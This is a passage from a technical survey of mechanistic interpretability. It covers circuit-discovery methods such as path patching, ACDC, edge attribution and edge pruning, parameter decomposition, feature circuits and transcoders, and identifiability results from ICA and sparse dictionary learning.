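Here x(i) is the stream that enters layer i, each h is the output of one attention head, and m is the output of the MLP layer. The heads read x(i), and the MLP reads x(i) plus the outputs of the heads in its own layer. Since x(i) is itself a sum of this kind, it can be expanded back to the input, so each component reads a sum with one term for the input and one for each earlier component. The component graph has an edge for each term. For example, if a component f reads a + b, the graph contains the edges a → f and b →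 f.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP. A head in the first layer reads only the input, so it has one incoming edge. A head in the last layer has 144, one from the input and 13 from each of the 11 earlier layers. The edges into every head, every MLP and the output total 11,611. But a head uses its input in three ways: to form a query (what to look for), a key (what to match against queries) and a value (what to pass on). Counting these as separate inputs gives 32,491 edges. Chen and colleagues report one circuit of 1,158 edges as 3.56% of the candidates, which fits the larger count.

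The equation leaves out biases and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a component reads it. The scale depends on the whole sum, so in a real model, a change to one term also slightly alters how the receiver reads the others.

None of this depends on the choice of axes, because replacing a head's whole output has the same effect on the model's answer whichever axes we use to describe it.

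### Patching one edge

An indirect-object prompt ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the answer is "Mary". A corrupted version ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", which changes the answer to "John". The metric is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A researcher might use these prompts to test the edge from head A, which helps suppress the repeated name, to head B, which moves the remaining name to the output.

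Path patching does this by changing only what B reads. During a run on the original prompt, the researcher subtracts A's original output a from B's input and adds a′, A's output on the corrupted prompt. Every other component still receives a. If r is what B normally reads and M is the metric as a function of B's input, the effect of the edge is

```
M(r) − M(r − a + a′)
```

The experiment determines this number exactly, but only for one replacement, one prompt (or the average over one set of prompts) and one metric, with the rest of the network left intact. It doesn't determine what A's output represents, how the edge behaves on other text, or what would happen if someone cut a second edge as well.

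Wang and colleagues published the indirect-object circuit in 2022 without using a feature dictionary. By Chen and colleagues' account, Wang's team showed that a sparse set of components causally supports the task and that ablating most of the rest has little effect. They called the heads that carry the remaining name to the output *name movers*. Disabling a name mover may reduce the metric only a little, even if that head was mostly responsible for the output, because backup heads that are largely inactive in ordinary runs can take over. Cutting a second component therefore matters a great deal in this circuit.

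Experiments on whole components can also leave the edges between them undetermined. The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* tests candidate circuits in a toy network by swapping activations between a clean and a corrupted run. Several candidates scored perfectly when their own activations were swapped. Swapping everything outside the candidate singled out one set of nodes, but every version of that circuit scored the same, whichever edges it had.

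### Searching the graph

Testing 32,491 edges by hand is impractical, so researchers have automated the search. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the full graph and patches one edge at a time. If the metric changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge. Otherwise it restores the edge. The remaining edges form the task circuit.

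Because the cuts accumulate, the result can depend on the order of testing. If B needs a signal from either A1 or A2, cutting the edge from A1 first changes nothing, so the search removes it. The edge from A2 is then essential, so the search keeps it. Testing the edge from A2 first would keep the edge from A1 instead. The search is also slow, since each edge requires a separate run of the model.

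Edge attribution patching, from Syed and colleagues, replaces these runs with a first-order approximation. For a small change in B's input, the metric changes by approximately the dot product of that change with the gradient ∇M, which lists how strongly the metric responds to each coordinate of the input:

```
M(r − a + a′) ≈ M(r) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(r)

estimated effect = (a − a′) · ∇M(r)
```

One backward pass computes the gradient at every receiver, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge on a pair of prompts. The researcher then keeps the edges whose scores exceed a threshold.

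The approximation breaks down when the replacement is large and the response is curved. Suppose r is B's input, A supplies all of r = 3, and the metric is M(r) = min(r, 1), which rises until r reaches 1 and then stays flat. Replacing A's output with 0 lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Attention can saturate in a similar way, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues warn in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that gradients then tend to underestimate the effect of ablation.

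Edge pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, searches for a circuit by optimisation. Each edge has a mask z, and the component it feeds receives z·a + (1 − z)·a′, where a is the edge's original activation and a′ is the patched one. Setting z = 1 therefore keeps the edge, and z = 0 patches it. Training adjusts all the masks together to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. Chen and colleagues report that methods of this kind tend to outperform testing one edge at a time. Joint training can detect that B needs at least one of A1 and A2, but the training objective doesn't favour either, and Chen and colleagues found indirect-object circuits that perform equally well despite having little overlap.

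### How the replacement value changes the ranking

All these methods replace the original value with another, commonly zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on a *counterfactual* prompt, such as the one with the giver's name changed. The choice of replacement can change how the same edges are ranked.

Suppose three edges feed the output, and the score for "Mary" is the sum of what they contribute. Edge A contributes about the same amount to every prediction. Edge B raises the scores of names when a name should come next. Edge C carries the information about which name is correct.

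| Edge | Original prompt | Average over general text | Counterfactual prompt | Effect of zero | Effect of average | Effect of counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An edge's effect is its contribution on the original prompt minus the replacement value. With zero as the replacement, A ranks first and C last. With the average, B ranks first and A last. With the counterfactual, only C has an effect. A researcher who could keep just one edge would report a different circuit for each replacement, though all nine effects are correct.

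The measured effects also depend on the dataset and metric. If the researcher averaged over indirect-object prompts instead of general text, B's average would be 3 and its effect would vanish. If A and B raise "John" as much as "Mary", they have no effect on the difference between the two scores, whatever replaces them. Setting A's contribution to 0 has a further disadvantage, because it is always about 5 in normal use and later components may respond unusually to an input they never encounter there.

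This problem arises in real circuits. Chen and colleagues write that circuits found with patched replacements typically fail when run alone, with every excluded edge set to zero. The patched values keep much of the original information, as they do for A and B in the example. Yu and colleagues therefore train the masks using zeros instead of patched values, so that the selected edges must perform the task by themselves. The resulting circuits meet a stricter test, but the right test depends on whether the researcher wants to include everything the task needs or only what distinguishes "Mary" from "John".

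### What an edge between two heads predicts

Critics of component graphs object that an edge between two heads shows little about what passes along it. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that attention patterns are often misleading and that whole layers are too coarse to be a network's natural parts. Suppose one head's output contains both the repeated name and its position in the sentence. Replacing only the name lowers the metric by 3, and replacing only the position raises it by 3. If the two effects add up, replacing the whole output leaves the metric unchanged, so ACDC would remove an edge that carries two relevant signals.

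A defender can reply that the edge still predicts the effects of interventions. If patching it lowers the metric by 4, repeating that patch will have the same effect, whatever A's output represents. This may be enough for someone who wants to know whether disabling a head would damage a behaviour.

Well-chosen prompts can also give some information about what an edge carries. If only the giver's name changes, an edge with a large effect must carry something that depends on the names. But this change alters both which name is repeated and where that name first appeared. To separate the two, a researcher could compare prompts that begin "John and Mary" with prompts that begin "Mary and John", keeping John as the giver in both. This requires no dictionary, but the researcher has to think of the relevant distinction beforehand.

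The reply therefore works for interventions on whole edges, but not for those that change only the name or only the position inside A's output, because many combinations of separate effects could give the same total. Predicting the effects of those narrower interventions requires dividing the network more finely.

### Splitting weights into mechanisms

One way to get a finer division without starting from features is to split up the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, call this a "parameters-first" approach. Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, writes all of a network's weights as a sum of parts, θ = P₁ + P₂ + …, where each part may span several heads or layers. Training has three aims:

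- **Faithfulness.** The parts must add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** On each input, gradients are used to estimate which parts matter most, and the network must produce nearly the same output using only those few.
- **Simplicity.** Each part should have low rank and involve few layers. A penalty on the singular values of its matrices encourages this.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has five columns, one for each feature, and a column matters only when its feature is present. The natural parts are therefore five matrices with one column each. The method found five such parts, and their columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones (1 means the same direction), though they were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition could have found at most two parts, because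 the matrix has rank two. On a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method found a part for each function, but some parts also partly computed another function.

This method needed a lot of compute, and it worked only if researchers chose the number of active parts well. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output. A second network predicts each piece's importance g, between 0 and 1, on each input. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, requires the output to stay nearly the same, and penalises high importance. Removing a piece with g = 0, fully or partly and in any combination with other unimportant pieces, must therefore leave the output nearly unchanged.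 The method recovered the five columns with a similarity of 1.000 and almost the correct lengths.

Agreement with the expected answer is weaker evidence when nobody is sure that answer is correct. In the network with 100 functions, the attribution-based method split the MLP's output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that were active together, which amounts to a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and his coauthors were initially unsure which result to expect. They now favour the single part and blame the earlier result on a poor choice for the number of active parts.

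### Results on language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to a toy transformer and to GPT-2 small. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention and MLP weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random masks can miss the most damaging combinations, so this version also searches for masks that change the output as much as possible. It adds a penalty on pieces that are important too often, which discourages one piece from combining unrelated functions.

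The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 active at each word position. With every piece switched on, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the active pieces, it was 2.94, a loss the original model had reached about 12% of the way through training. The search for damaging masks moved the output moderately far from the original's after 20 steps, and after 320 steps the divergence was almost 50 times larger.

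Most of the attention pieces spread across several heads. One query piece and one key piece together made several heads in the same layer attend to recent words. Removing their interaction destroyed this attention in every head where it had been strong. A graph whose nodes are heads would split this mechanism across several nodes.

The choice of ablation still affects the circuit. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that could predict "her" with everything else switched off, at a probability of 0.895. But restoring the worst combination of other pieces reduced the probability to below 0.0005. A search for a circuit that could withstand such combinations kept 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. The six-piece circuit leaves out most of what the model uses to suppress other predictions.

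Bushnaq and colleagues' claim that working with weights avoids having to choose a baseline for activations is only partly true, because switching off a rank-one piece sets its contribution to a baseline of zero. In a prompt where the model had to close an angle bracket, removing one output piece from the last attention layer essentially destroyed the prediction. Removing the other output pieces that the circuit used in that layer only lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.498. The researchers suspect that the first piece mainly keeps activations at their usual size, much like edge A in the example.

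Researchers can use the pieces to predict the effects of some new interventions. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was active at the start of emoticons. When they changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects. They also chose this task because the relevant pieces looked unusually specialised.

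### Whether the split is unique

The evidence for these decompositions is experimental, and the papers that introduced them don't prove that they are unique. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) does prove that, under certain conditions, the function a ReLU network computes determines its weights, except for the order of the neurons and positive rescaling. But that theorem is about finding unknown weights, whereas parameter decomposition starts with known weights and has to decide how to divide them.

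Requiring the pieces to add up to the weights leaves many possible answers. The identity matrix, for example, is the sum of two rank-one pieces in more than one way:

```
| 1  0 |     | 1  0 |     | 0  0 |     | 0.5  0.5 |     |  0.5  −0.5 |
| 0  1 |  =  | 0  0 |  +  | 0  1 |  =  | 0.5  0.5 |  +  | −0.5   0.5 |
```

If every input needs both coordinates, both splits use two pieces every time, and the training objective has little basis for choosing between them. If some inputs use only the first coordinate, the first split needs one piece for them and the second needs two, so minimality favours the first. Any uniqueness theorem would therefore probably have to assume that the inputs use the mechanisms separately often enough, because when pieces are always active together, at best their sum is identifiable. The causal theorems similarly require the environments to vary.

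The language-model results suggest this ambiguity matters in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with different random seeds and matched each piece to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions the pieces read from, 0.48 for the directions they write to, and 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices. Before training, these figures were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. *Transcoders*, which imitate an MLP layer using sparse features, reached 0.81 with their usual training, but only 0.44 when trained on the model's final output, as the weight pieces were. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt there is a single correct decomposition and think there may be a space of equally good ones.

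Parameter decomposition, too, can begin without a dictionary of features, but a successful split of the weights produces one. Braun and colleagues point out that the five parts of the toy network imply five directions in its two-dimensional hidden layer, which are the directions of its features. If several splits fit equally well, they may imply different features as well as different circuits.

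## The case for features first, and what nonlinear ICA supports

Many interpretability researchers look for features first and circuits second. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step approach used by their team at Anthropic, which finds interpretable building blocks and then works out how they interact to produce an output. Sharkey and colleagues also begin reverse engineering by dividing the network into parts, then describe the parts and test the descriptions.

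The argument for identifying features first is that an edge relates two variables, so the wrong variables give the wrong edges. Suppose a network has one feature for French text and another for legal text, and only the first activates a later feature for accented letters. A researcher whose dictionary has a single "French or legal" direction would draw an edge from it to the accent feature, and would wrongly expect an English contract to activate that feature. In *Understanding Language Models 1*, Song (2026) makes the argument in causal terms, with features as causal variables and a circuit as a causal graph over them. Researchers know from a transformer's architecture how variables can interact, but they still have to find the variables.

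Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) add a practical reason in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Circuits made of heads or neurons are hard to use because each part does several unrelated jobs. Some methods test finer units, but only for a concept the researcher already has in mind and has collected data about. Discovering mechanisms nobody anticipated therefore requires having the right fine-grained unit first.

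Wrong variables do not always give wrong edges, since the blends that Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem permits leave the whole graph intact. But the theorem guarantees this only when its assumptions hold, and rotating the axes of the two-edge layer was enough to double the number of edges.

### Three ways to draw an edge between features

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their nodes are the SAE features at each word position, plus *error nodes* that hold whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. To study subject–verb agreement, they compared prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", using the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" as a metric. An edge's weight estimates how much this metric changes when an upstream feature u changes and only the downstream feature d passes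 the change on:

```
weight = (metric's response to d) × (d's response to u) × (change in u)
```

Suppose the plural prompt raises a plural-noun feature by 2, each unit of that feature raises a plural-verb feature by 0.5, and each unit of the plural-verb feature raises the metric by 3. The edge between the two features then has weight 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. If the plural-verb feature had no effect on the metric, the weight would be zero, however strongly the plural-noun feature drove it. Because the weights depend on the task metric, the result is a circuit for that task, with features as its nodes.

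Fewer than 100 of these nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the features, because a single error node can carry a lot of information. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in activations, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

Better evidence comes from an edit to a classifier that was supposed to recognise professions. Gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data, and the classifier's accuracy on balanced data was only 61.9%. Accuracy rose to 88.5% after a person inspected the circuit and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to the task. This result supports the choice of nodes but provides little evidence about the edges.

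These edges also hold only for the prompts that produced them. An SAE feature before an MLP layer is connected to one after it through all the layer's neurons, whose responses vary with the input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) imagine a patching experiment in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The experiment wouldn't show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do.

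Their solution is to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder. Each of its features has an *encoder* vector e, which determines what activates it, and a *decoder* vector d, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer is

```
contribution = aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)
```

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i on the current input, while the dot product depends only on the weights. If the dot product is 1.5, the contribution is 3 when aᵢ = 2 and zero when feature i is inactive. Rescaling a feature changes the dot product but not the contribution, so ranking edges by the dot product alone requires a standard length for the decoder vectors. The same calculation can link a feature directly to the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring word fragments were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that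 it responds to Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison on a larger model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features, so the simpler edges did not obviously make the features harder to interpret.

The third method, the *attribution graph*, extends this calculation to a whole model on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues train a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values for the prompt, and add error nodes to correct the reconstruction. Every remaining path between features is linear. An edge is the source's activation multiplied by a weight summed over all these paths, and the edges into a feature add up to its input.

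Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The three main paths in the attribution graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and pass through features that promote each word's first letter. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't show because it holds attention patterns fixed. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through features.

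The substitute model reproduces the original's output exactly because its error nodes correct any differences, so the match doesn't show whether the two use the same mechanisms. Without these corrections, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model agreed with the original's top prediction on half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore perturb features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. The changes were generally consistent with the graph qualitatively, with some deviations.

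| Edge | What it measures | Depends on the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuit | Effect on a task metric that passes through both features | Yes |
| Transcoder dot product | How strongly one feature's output matches another's input | No |
| Attribution graph | Contribution to the later feature's input on one prompt | Yes |

These definitions can disagree even when applied to the same features. Ameisen and colleagues found that weights shared across prompts are often harder to interpret than attribution graphs because of interference, where features whose directions overlap can have a large weight between them without taking part in the same computation. But all three use the feature directions, so an error in the dictionary can produce an error in any of them.

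### Linear mixtures and the Gaussian exception

The oldest theorems about recovering hidden variables concern linear *independent component analysis* (ICA). *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews this work. Linear ICA models the observed data as x = As, where s lists independent hidden variables, called *sources*, and A is an unknown invertible matrix. For example, s might be two voices and x the recordings from two microphones.

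ICA fails if the sources are Gaussian. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the sources by any angle therefore gives two new independent standard Gaussians, and building the opposite rotation into the mixing matrix A leaves the observations unchanged. A also has four entries, but a two-dimensional Gaussian has only three parameters apart from its mean (two variances and a covariance), so the distribution of the observations can't determine A.

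Other distributions don't have this symmetry. Two independent uniform sources fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the new coordinates are dependent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees preserve independence. In general, independent non-Gaussian sources are identifiable up to order, sign and scale. This ambiguity is harmless for a graph that has an edge wherever a weight is non-zero.

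Sparse features, which are zero on most inputs, are far from Gaussian, so they meet this condition easily. But the basic theorem assumes as many observations as sources, which superposition rules out.

### Why independence fails under nonlinear mixing

If the mixing can be any invertible function, non-Gaussian sources no longer help. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and published a fuller version in 1999. One construction turns any two continuous observations into independent variables:

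```
u1 = the fraction of all data with first coordinate below x1
u2 = among data with this same x1, the fraction with
     second coordinate below x2
```

u₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of u₁. Since u₁ is just x₁ on another scale, any observed variable could count as an independent component. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) call this consequence absurd in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*.

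To see how this affects a graph, let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and observe x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. Starting the construction from x₁ returns the true sources. Starting from x₂ returns two other variables. When the sum is at most 1, they are

```
v1 = (s1 + s2)² / 2        v2 = s1 / (s1 + s2)
```

For the sources (0.2, 0.6), the second solution gives (0.32, 0.25). Over the whole dataset, v₁ and v₂ are also independent and uniform, so testing for independence can't distinguish the two solutions. A feature in the next layer that depends only on s₂ has one incoming edge in the first solution and two in the second, because computing s₂ requires both v₁ and v₂.

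There are infinitely many other independent pairs. One can transform each source separately so that it is Gaussian, then rotate every point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. Each rule for choosing the angle gives another independent pair.

Joshi and colleagues conclude from results of this kind that unsupervised recovery of hidden variables is impossible without additional structure. They add that readable features don't prove recovery, since automated interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. The impossibility result applies to methods that don't assume features add up linearly. SAEs do assume this, so the result doesn't directly refute them, but Song treats linearity as a useful approximation that may not hold for the true causal variables.

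### What time and auxiliary variables add

Researchers can rule out these alternatives by also observing an *auxiliary variable* u, such as a class label or a position in time. The sources must be independent of one another for each value of u, and their distributions must change with u.

A change in variance can help identify independent sources. If two independent Gaussian sources both have variance 1, a 45-degree rotation is undetectable. But if the first source's variance rises to 4 in another part of the data, the rotated coordinates have a covariance of 1.5 there, so they can't be the independent sources.

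*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) introduces time-contrastive learning, which uses such changes in a time series. The method divides the series into segments and trains a network to classify each observation by segment. The best possible classifier must compute how many times more likely an observation is in one segment than in another. For zero-mean Gaussian sources with changing variances, the logarithm of this ratio is a weighted sum of the squared sources plus a constant. The network's last hidden layer therefore contains a linear mixture of the squares, which linear ICA can separate.

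The method doesn't determine the order of the sources, and it recovers each one only up to a separate transformation. In the Gaussian example, the transformation is squaring, so the method recovers each source's magnitude but not its sign. A related method, *permutation-contrastive learning*, trains a network to distinguish pairs of observations that are adjacent in time from pairs that aren't. It works even if all the sources have the same unchanging distribution, provided that each depends on its own past in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way. It also leaves the order and a separate transformation of each source undetermined.

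The *identifiable variational autoencoder* (iVAE), which Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns the mixing and the sources' distributions together. If each of the n sources has a distribution with k parameters that vary with u, the iVAE theorem requires at least nk + 1 values of u, and the parameters must vary in sufficiently different ways. If both the mean and the variance of each Gaussian source change, only the order and a separate transformation of each source remain unknown. If only the means change and all the variances stay at 1, any rotation of the sources gives another set of independent Gaussians with different means, so the recovered sources may still be linear mixtures of the true ones.

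For a language model, the auxiliary variable might be a document's language or subject. The choice limits what one can separate. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, sentiment and topic always change together in the data, so no method can recover them as two variables.

These theorems support the features-first order in one respect, because they identify the variables without first estimating any edges. But independence given u is itself an assumption about structure. It means the sources don't influence one another and have no common cause except u. Features in the same layer of a network often have other common causes, because they are computed from the same earlier features. For example, if u is a document's language, it may not account for all the dependence between a feature for France and one for Paris.

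### What an optimal classifier recovers

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when ordinary classification is enough to recover hidden variables. In their model, an invertible function turns n hidden variables z into an input, and a network turns the input into a representation h(z) of m numbers, where m is the *width*. A linear readout U then predicts the label. The true label probabilities are a softmax of W\*z, so the log-odds between any two labels are linear in the hidden variables. Width matters relative to the *effective dimension* n′, the number of independent combinations of hidden variables that affect the labels. If 16 hidden variables affect the labels only through 8 independent combinations, n′ is 8.

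Their first theorem says that if m ≥ n′, every optimal network satisfies

```
h(z) = A z + ν(z)        U A = W*
```

The term ν(z) can take any form but has no effect on the predictions. A network of sufficient width can match the true probabilities exactly, so an optimal one must do so. For any two labels y and y′, the log odds then agree:

```
(u_y − u_y′) · h(z) = (w_y − w_y′) · z
```

The right-hand side is linear in z, so the part of h that affects predictions must also be linear in z. To achieve this, the network may have to undo a complicated nonlinear function. But A can be any matrix that fits, and if n′ is smaller than n, Az contains only the linear combinations of z's components that matter for the labels.

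If m < n′, recovery up to a linear map fails except in special cases. A linear representation this narrow sends some inputs that need different predictions to the same point. Zhou and Klindt prove that it can't be optimal, because adjusting it locally would lower the loss. The proof requires the hidden variables to fill some region of their space. Exactly sparse variables don't, because most of them are zero on any input, so the result doesn't apply to the case that motivates SAEs. It doesn't apply to superposition either, unless the labels depend on more combinations of the hidden variables than the layer has dimensions.

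Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with an effective dimension of 8 and widths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear one for three distributions of the hidden variables, with ten random seeds in each case. At widths 2, 4 and 6, the nonlinear encoder always predicted the label probabilities better, by a margin that shrank as the width approached 8. At 8 and 10, both were nearly perfect. This fits the theorems well, but the experiment measured prediction quality and did not test whether the hidden variables could be recovered.

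### From a linear map to single variables

Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which the linear mixture can be resolved into single variables. In the first, the label comes before the hidden variables, as when someone chooses a digit and then draws it. The width, the effective dimension and the number of hidden variables must all be equal. The hidden variables and the activations can't be negative, and among the optimal networks, training must choose one with the lowest energy, meaning the smallest average squared activation. (The theorem also fixes the total variance within classes, so that the network can't save energy by shrinking everything.)

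A neuron that blends two variables wastes energy under these conditions. Expanding (z₁ + z₂)² gives the term 2z₁z₂, whose average is positive when neither variable can be negative. Giving each variable its own neuron removes this term. Zhou and Klindt prove that in every lowest-energy solution, each neuron encodes exactly one variable, up to a positive scale.

In practice, training did not reliably find this solution. With five hidden variables, only 3 of 10 runs reached an average correlation of 0.90 between the neurons and the matching variables within a million updates. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, all 10 did. The result held when the variables were moderately dependent on each other, but it relied heavily on their being non-negative. Flipping the sign of each variable at random 10% of the time reduced the correlation from 0.99 to 0.77, and flipping it half the time reduced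 it to 0.05.

The second set of conditions allows more hidden variables than neurons. The variables come first and determine the label, at most k of them are non-zero at once, and the width is at least n′. The combinations that affect the labels must also satisfy a *spark condition*, which ensures that different k-sparse lists of variables always produce different combinations. Zhou and Klindt prove that the network preserves this property, so exactly one k-sparse z fits each value of Az.

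This recovers z if A is known. An SAE has to learn A as well, and the theorem doesn't prove that it can. In the experiments, which used 16 hidden variables and 8 dimensions, sparse regression with the supervised method recovered the variables almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which saw only the activations, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, and did notably worse with two or three.

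Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of recovery in real systems, where nobody knows the true variables. If two networks have isolated the same variables, a neuron that responds selectively in one should have a close counterpart in the other. They scored each neuron's interpretability and measured its highest correlation with any neuron in the other system. The two measures were positively related in all twelve comparisons among four vision models, and more weakly among GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. Between two macaques, the relationships were also positive (r = 0.158 and 0.135) but not statistically significant (p = 0.099 and 0.312).

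This is indirect evidence for the theory. The networks may share selective neurons because they learned from similar data, even if they don't satisfy the conditions of either theorem. The comparisons also match individual neurons, so they don't test whether any edges agree.

### Why a linear map does not fix the edges

The equation UA = W\* already shows the problem for a graph. Suppose two hidden variables, fur and wings, determine the scores of three labels. The network represents their sum and difference, h₁ = fur + wings and h₂ = fur − wings, which the first theorem allows. The weights are then

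```
           true variables           network's coordinates
           fur      wings             h1        h2
cat         1         0               0.5       0.5
bird        0         1               0.5      −0.5
fish       −1        −1              −1         0
```

Both sets of weights give every animal the same scores. In the true graph, "cat" depends only on fur and "bird" only on wings. In the network's coordinates, each depends on both variables, and "fish" loses one of its edges. A researcher who has U but not A can't tell which graph is right. The problem is worse between two hidden layers, because each layer can have its own unknown linear map. Only the rank of the connection is then certain to stay the same.

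Recovering the features up to a linear map is enough for a linear classifier, but it doesn't determine which directions to use as nodes in a circuit. Only some of the theorems show that those directions can be recovered too.

| Result | Remaining ambiguity | Effect on edges |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ICA, non-Gaussian sources | Order, sign and scale | Pattern preserved |
| Linear ICA, Gaussian sources | Any rotation | Edges can appear or vanish |
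| Nonlinear ICA, independence alone | Nonlinear mixing | Edges can appear or vanish |
| Time-contrastive learning | Order and a function of each source | Pattern preserved if the functions are invertible |
| iVAE, Gaussian means and variances change | Order and a function of each source | Pattern preserved if the functions are invertible |
| iVAE, only Gaussian means change | Linear mixing | Edges can appear or vanish |
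| Zhou and Klindt, sufficient width | Linear mixing | Edges can appear or vanish |
| Zhou and Klindt, non-negative and low-energy | Order and positive scale | Pattern preserved |

"Pattern preserved" means that the same variables influence one another, even if the strengths differ. For this to follow, the theorem must hold at both ends of an edge, but Zhou and Klindt's results cover only the layer that feeds the linear readout. Their non-negative, low-energy result also excludes superposition, because it requires one neuron for each variable. When there are more features than neurons, identifying the edges depends on whether sparse dictionary learning can find the columns of A from activations alone.

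## Whether sparse autoencoders find a unique dictionary

Sparse dictionary learning estimates a layer's feature directions and their strengths together from the layer's activations alone. It models each activation as y = Da, where the dictionary D contains the directions, scaled to length one, and the *code* a lists their strengths, at most k of which are non-zero. An SAE is a fast, approximate way to solve this problem.

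The solution can fail to be unique in two ways. The same activation may have several codes under one dictionary, or several dictionaries may fit all the activations equally well. Either can change a circuit's edges, and a guarantee against one does not rule out the other.

### Unique codes and unique dictionaries

A code with at most k non-zero entries is unique if the *spark* of the dictionary D is greater than 2k. The spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns. If two such codes, a and b, give the same activation, then D(a − b) = 0, and a − b has at most 2k non-zero entries. Since the spark is greater than 2k, every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, so a = b. Zhou and Klindt's sparse theorem relies on this guarantee, which assumes we already know the dictionary.

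Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable. The *mutual coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different columns, is easier to compute. Any s columns are independent if (s − 1)μ < 1, so codes are unique if (2k − 1)μ < 1. This test is too strict for real SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes SAEs trained with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and k = 40. They would pass only if μ were below 0.013, but μ is at least about 0.033 for any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. Randomly chosen directions would still have a spark of 769, far above the 80 it must exceed, so unique codes are possible even though coherence can't prove them.

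Unique codes don't imply a unique dictionary. Suppose two features are active together in every sample. The samples then fill a plane, and any two independent directions in that plane explain them equally well. Each pair of directions gives every sample exactly one code, but nothing in the data favours one pair over another.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that sufficiently varied samples remove this ambiguity. If the true dictionary has a spark above 2k, meaning that any 2k of its columns are linearly independent, then there are sets of samples for which any dictionary of the same size that fits them with k-sparse codes must contain the same directions, up to order and scale.

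When k = 1, each sample is a multiple of one feature's direction, so one sample per feature is enough. When k = 2, the samples in which only features 1 and 2 are active lie in a plane. A rival dictionary has a limited number of pairs of columns, so if there are enough of these samples, two linearly independent ones must be combinations of the same pair. That pair must then span the same plane. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 only along the direction of feature 1, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction too.

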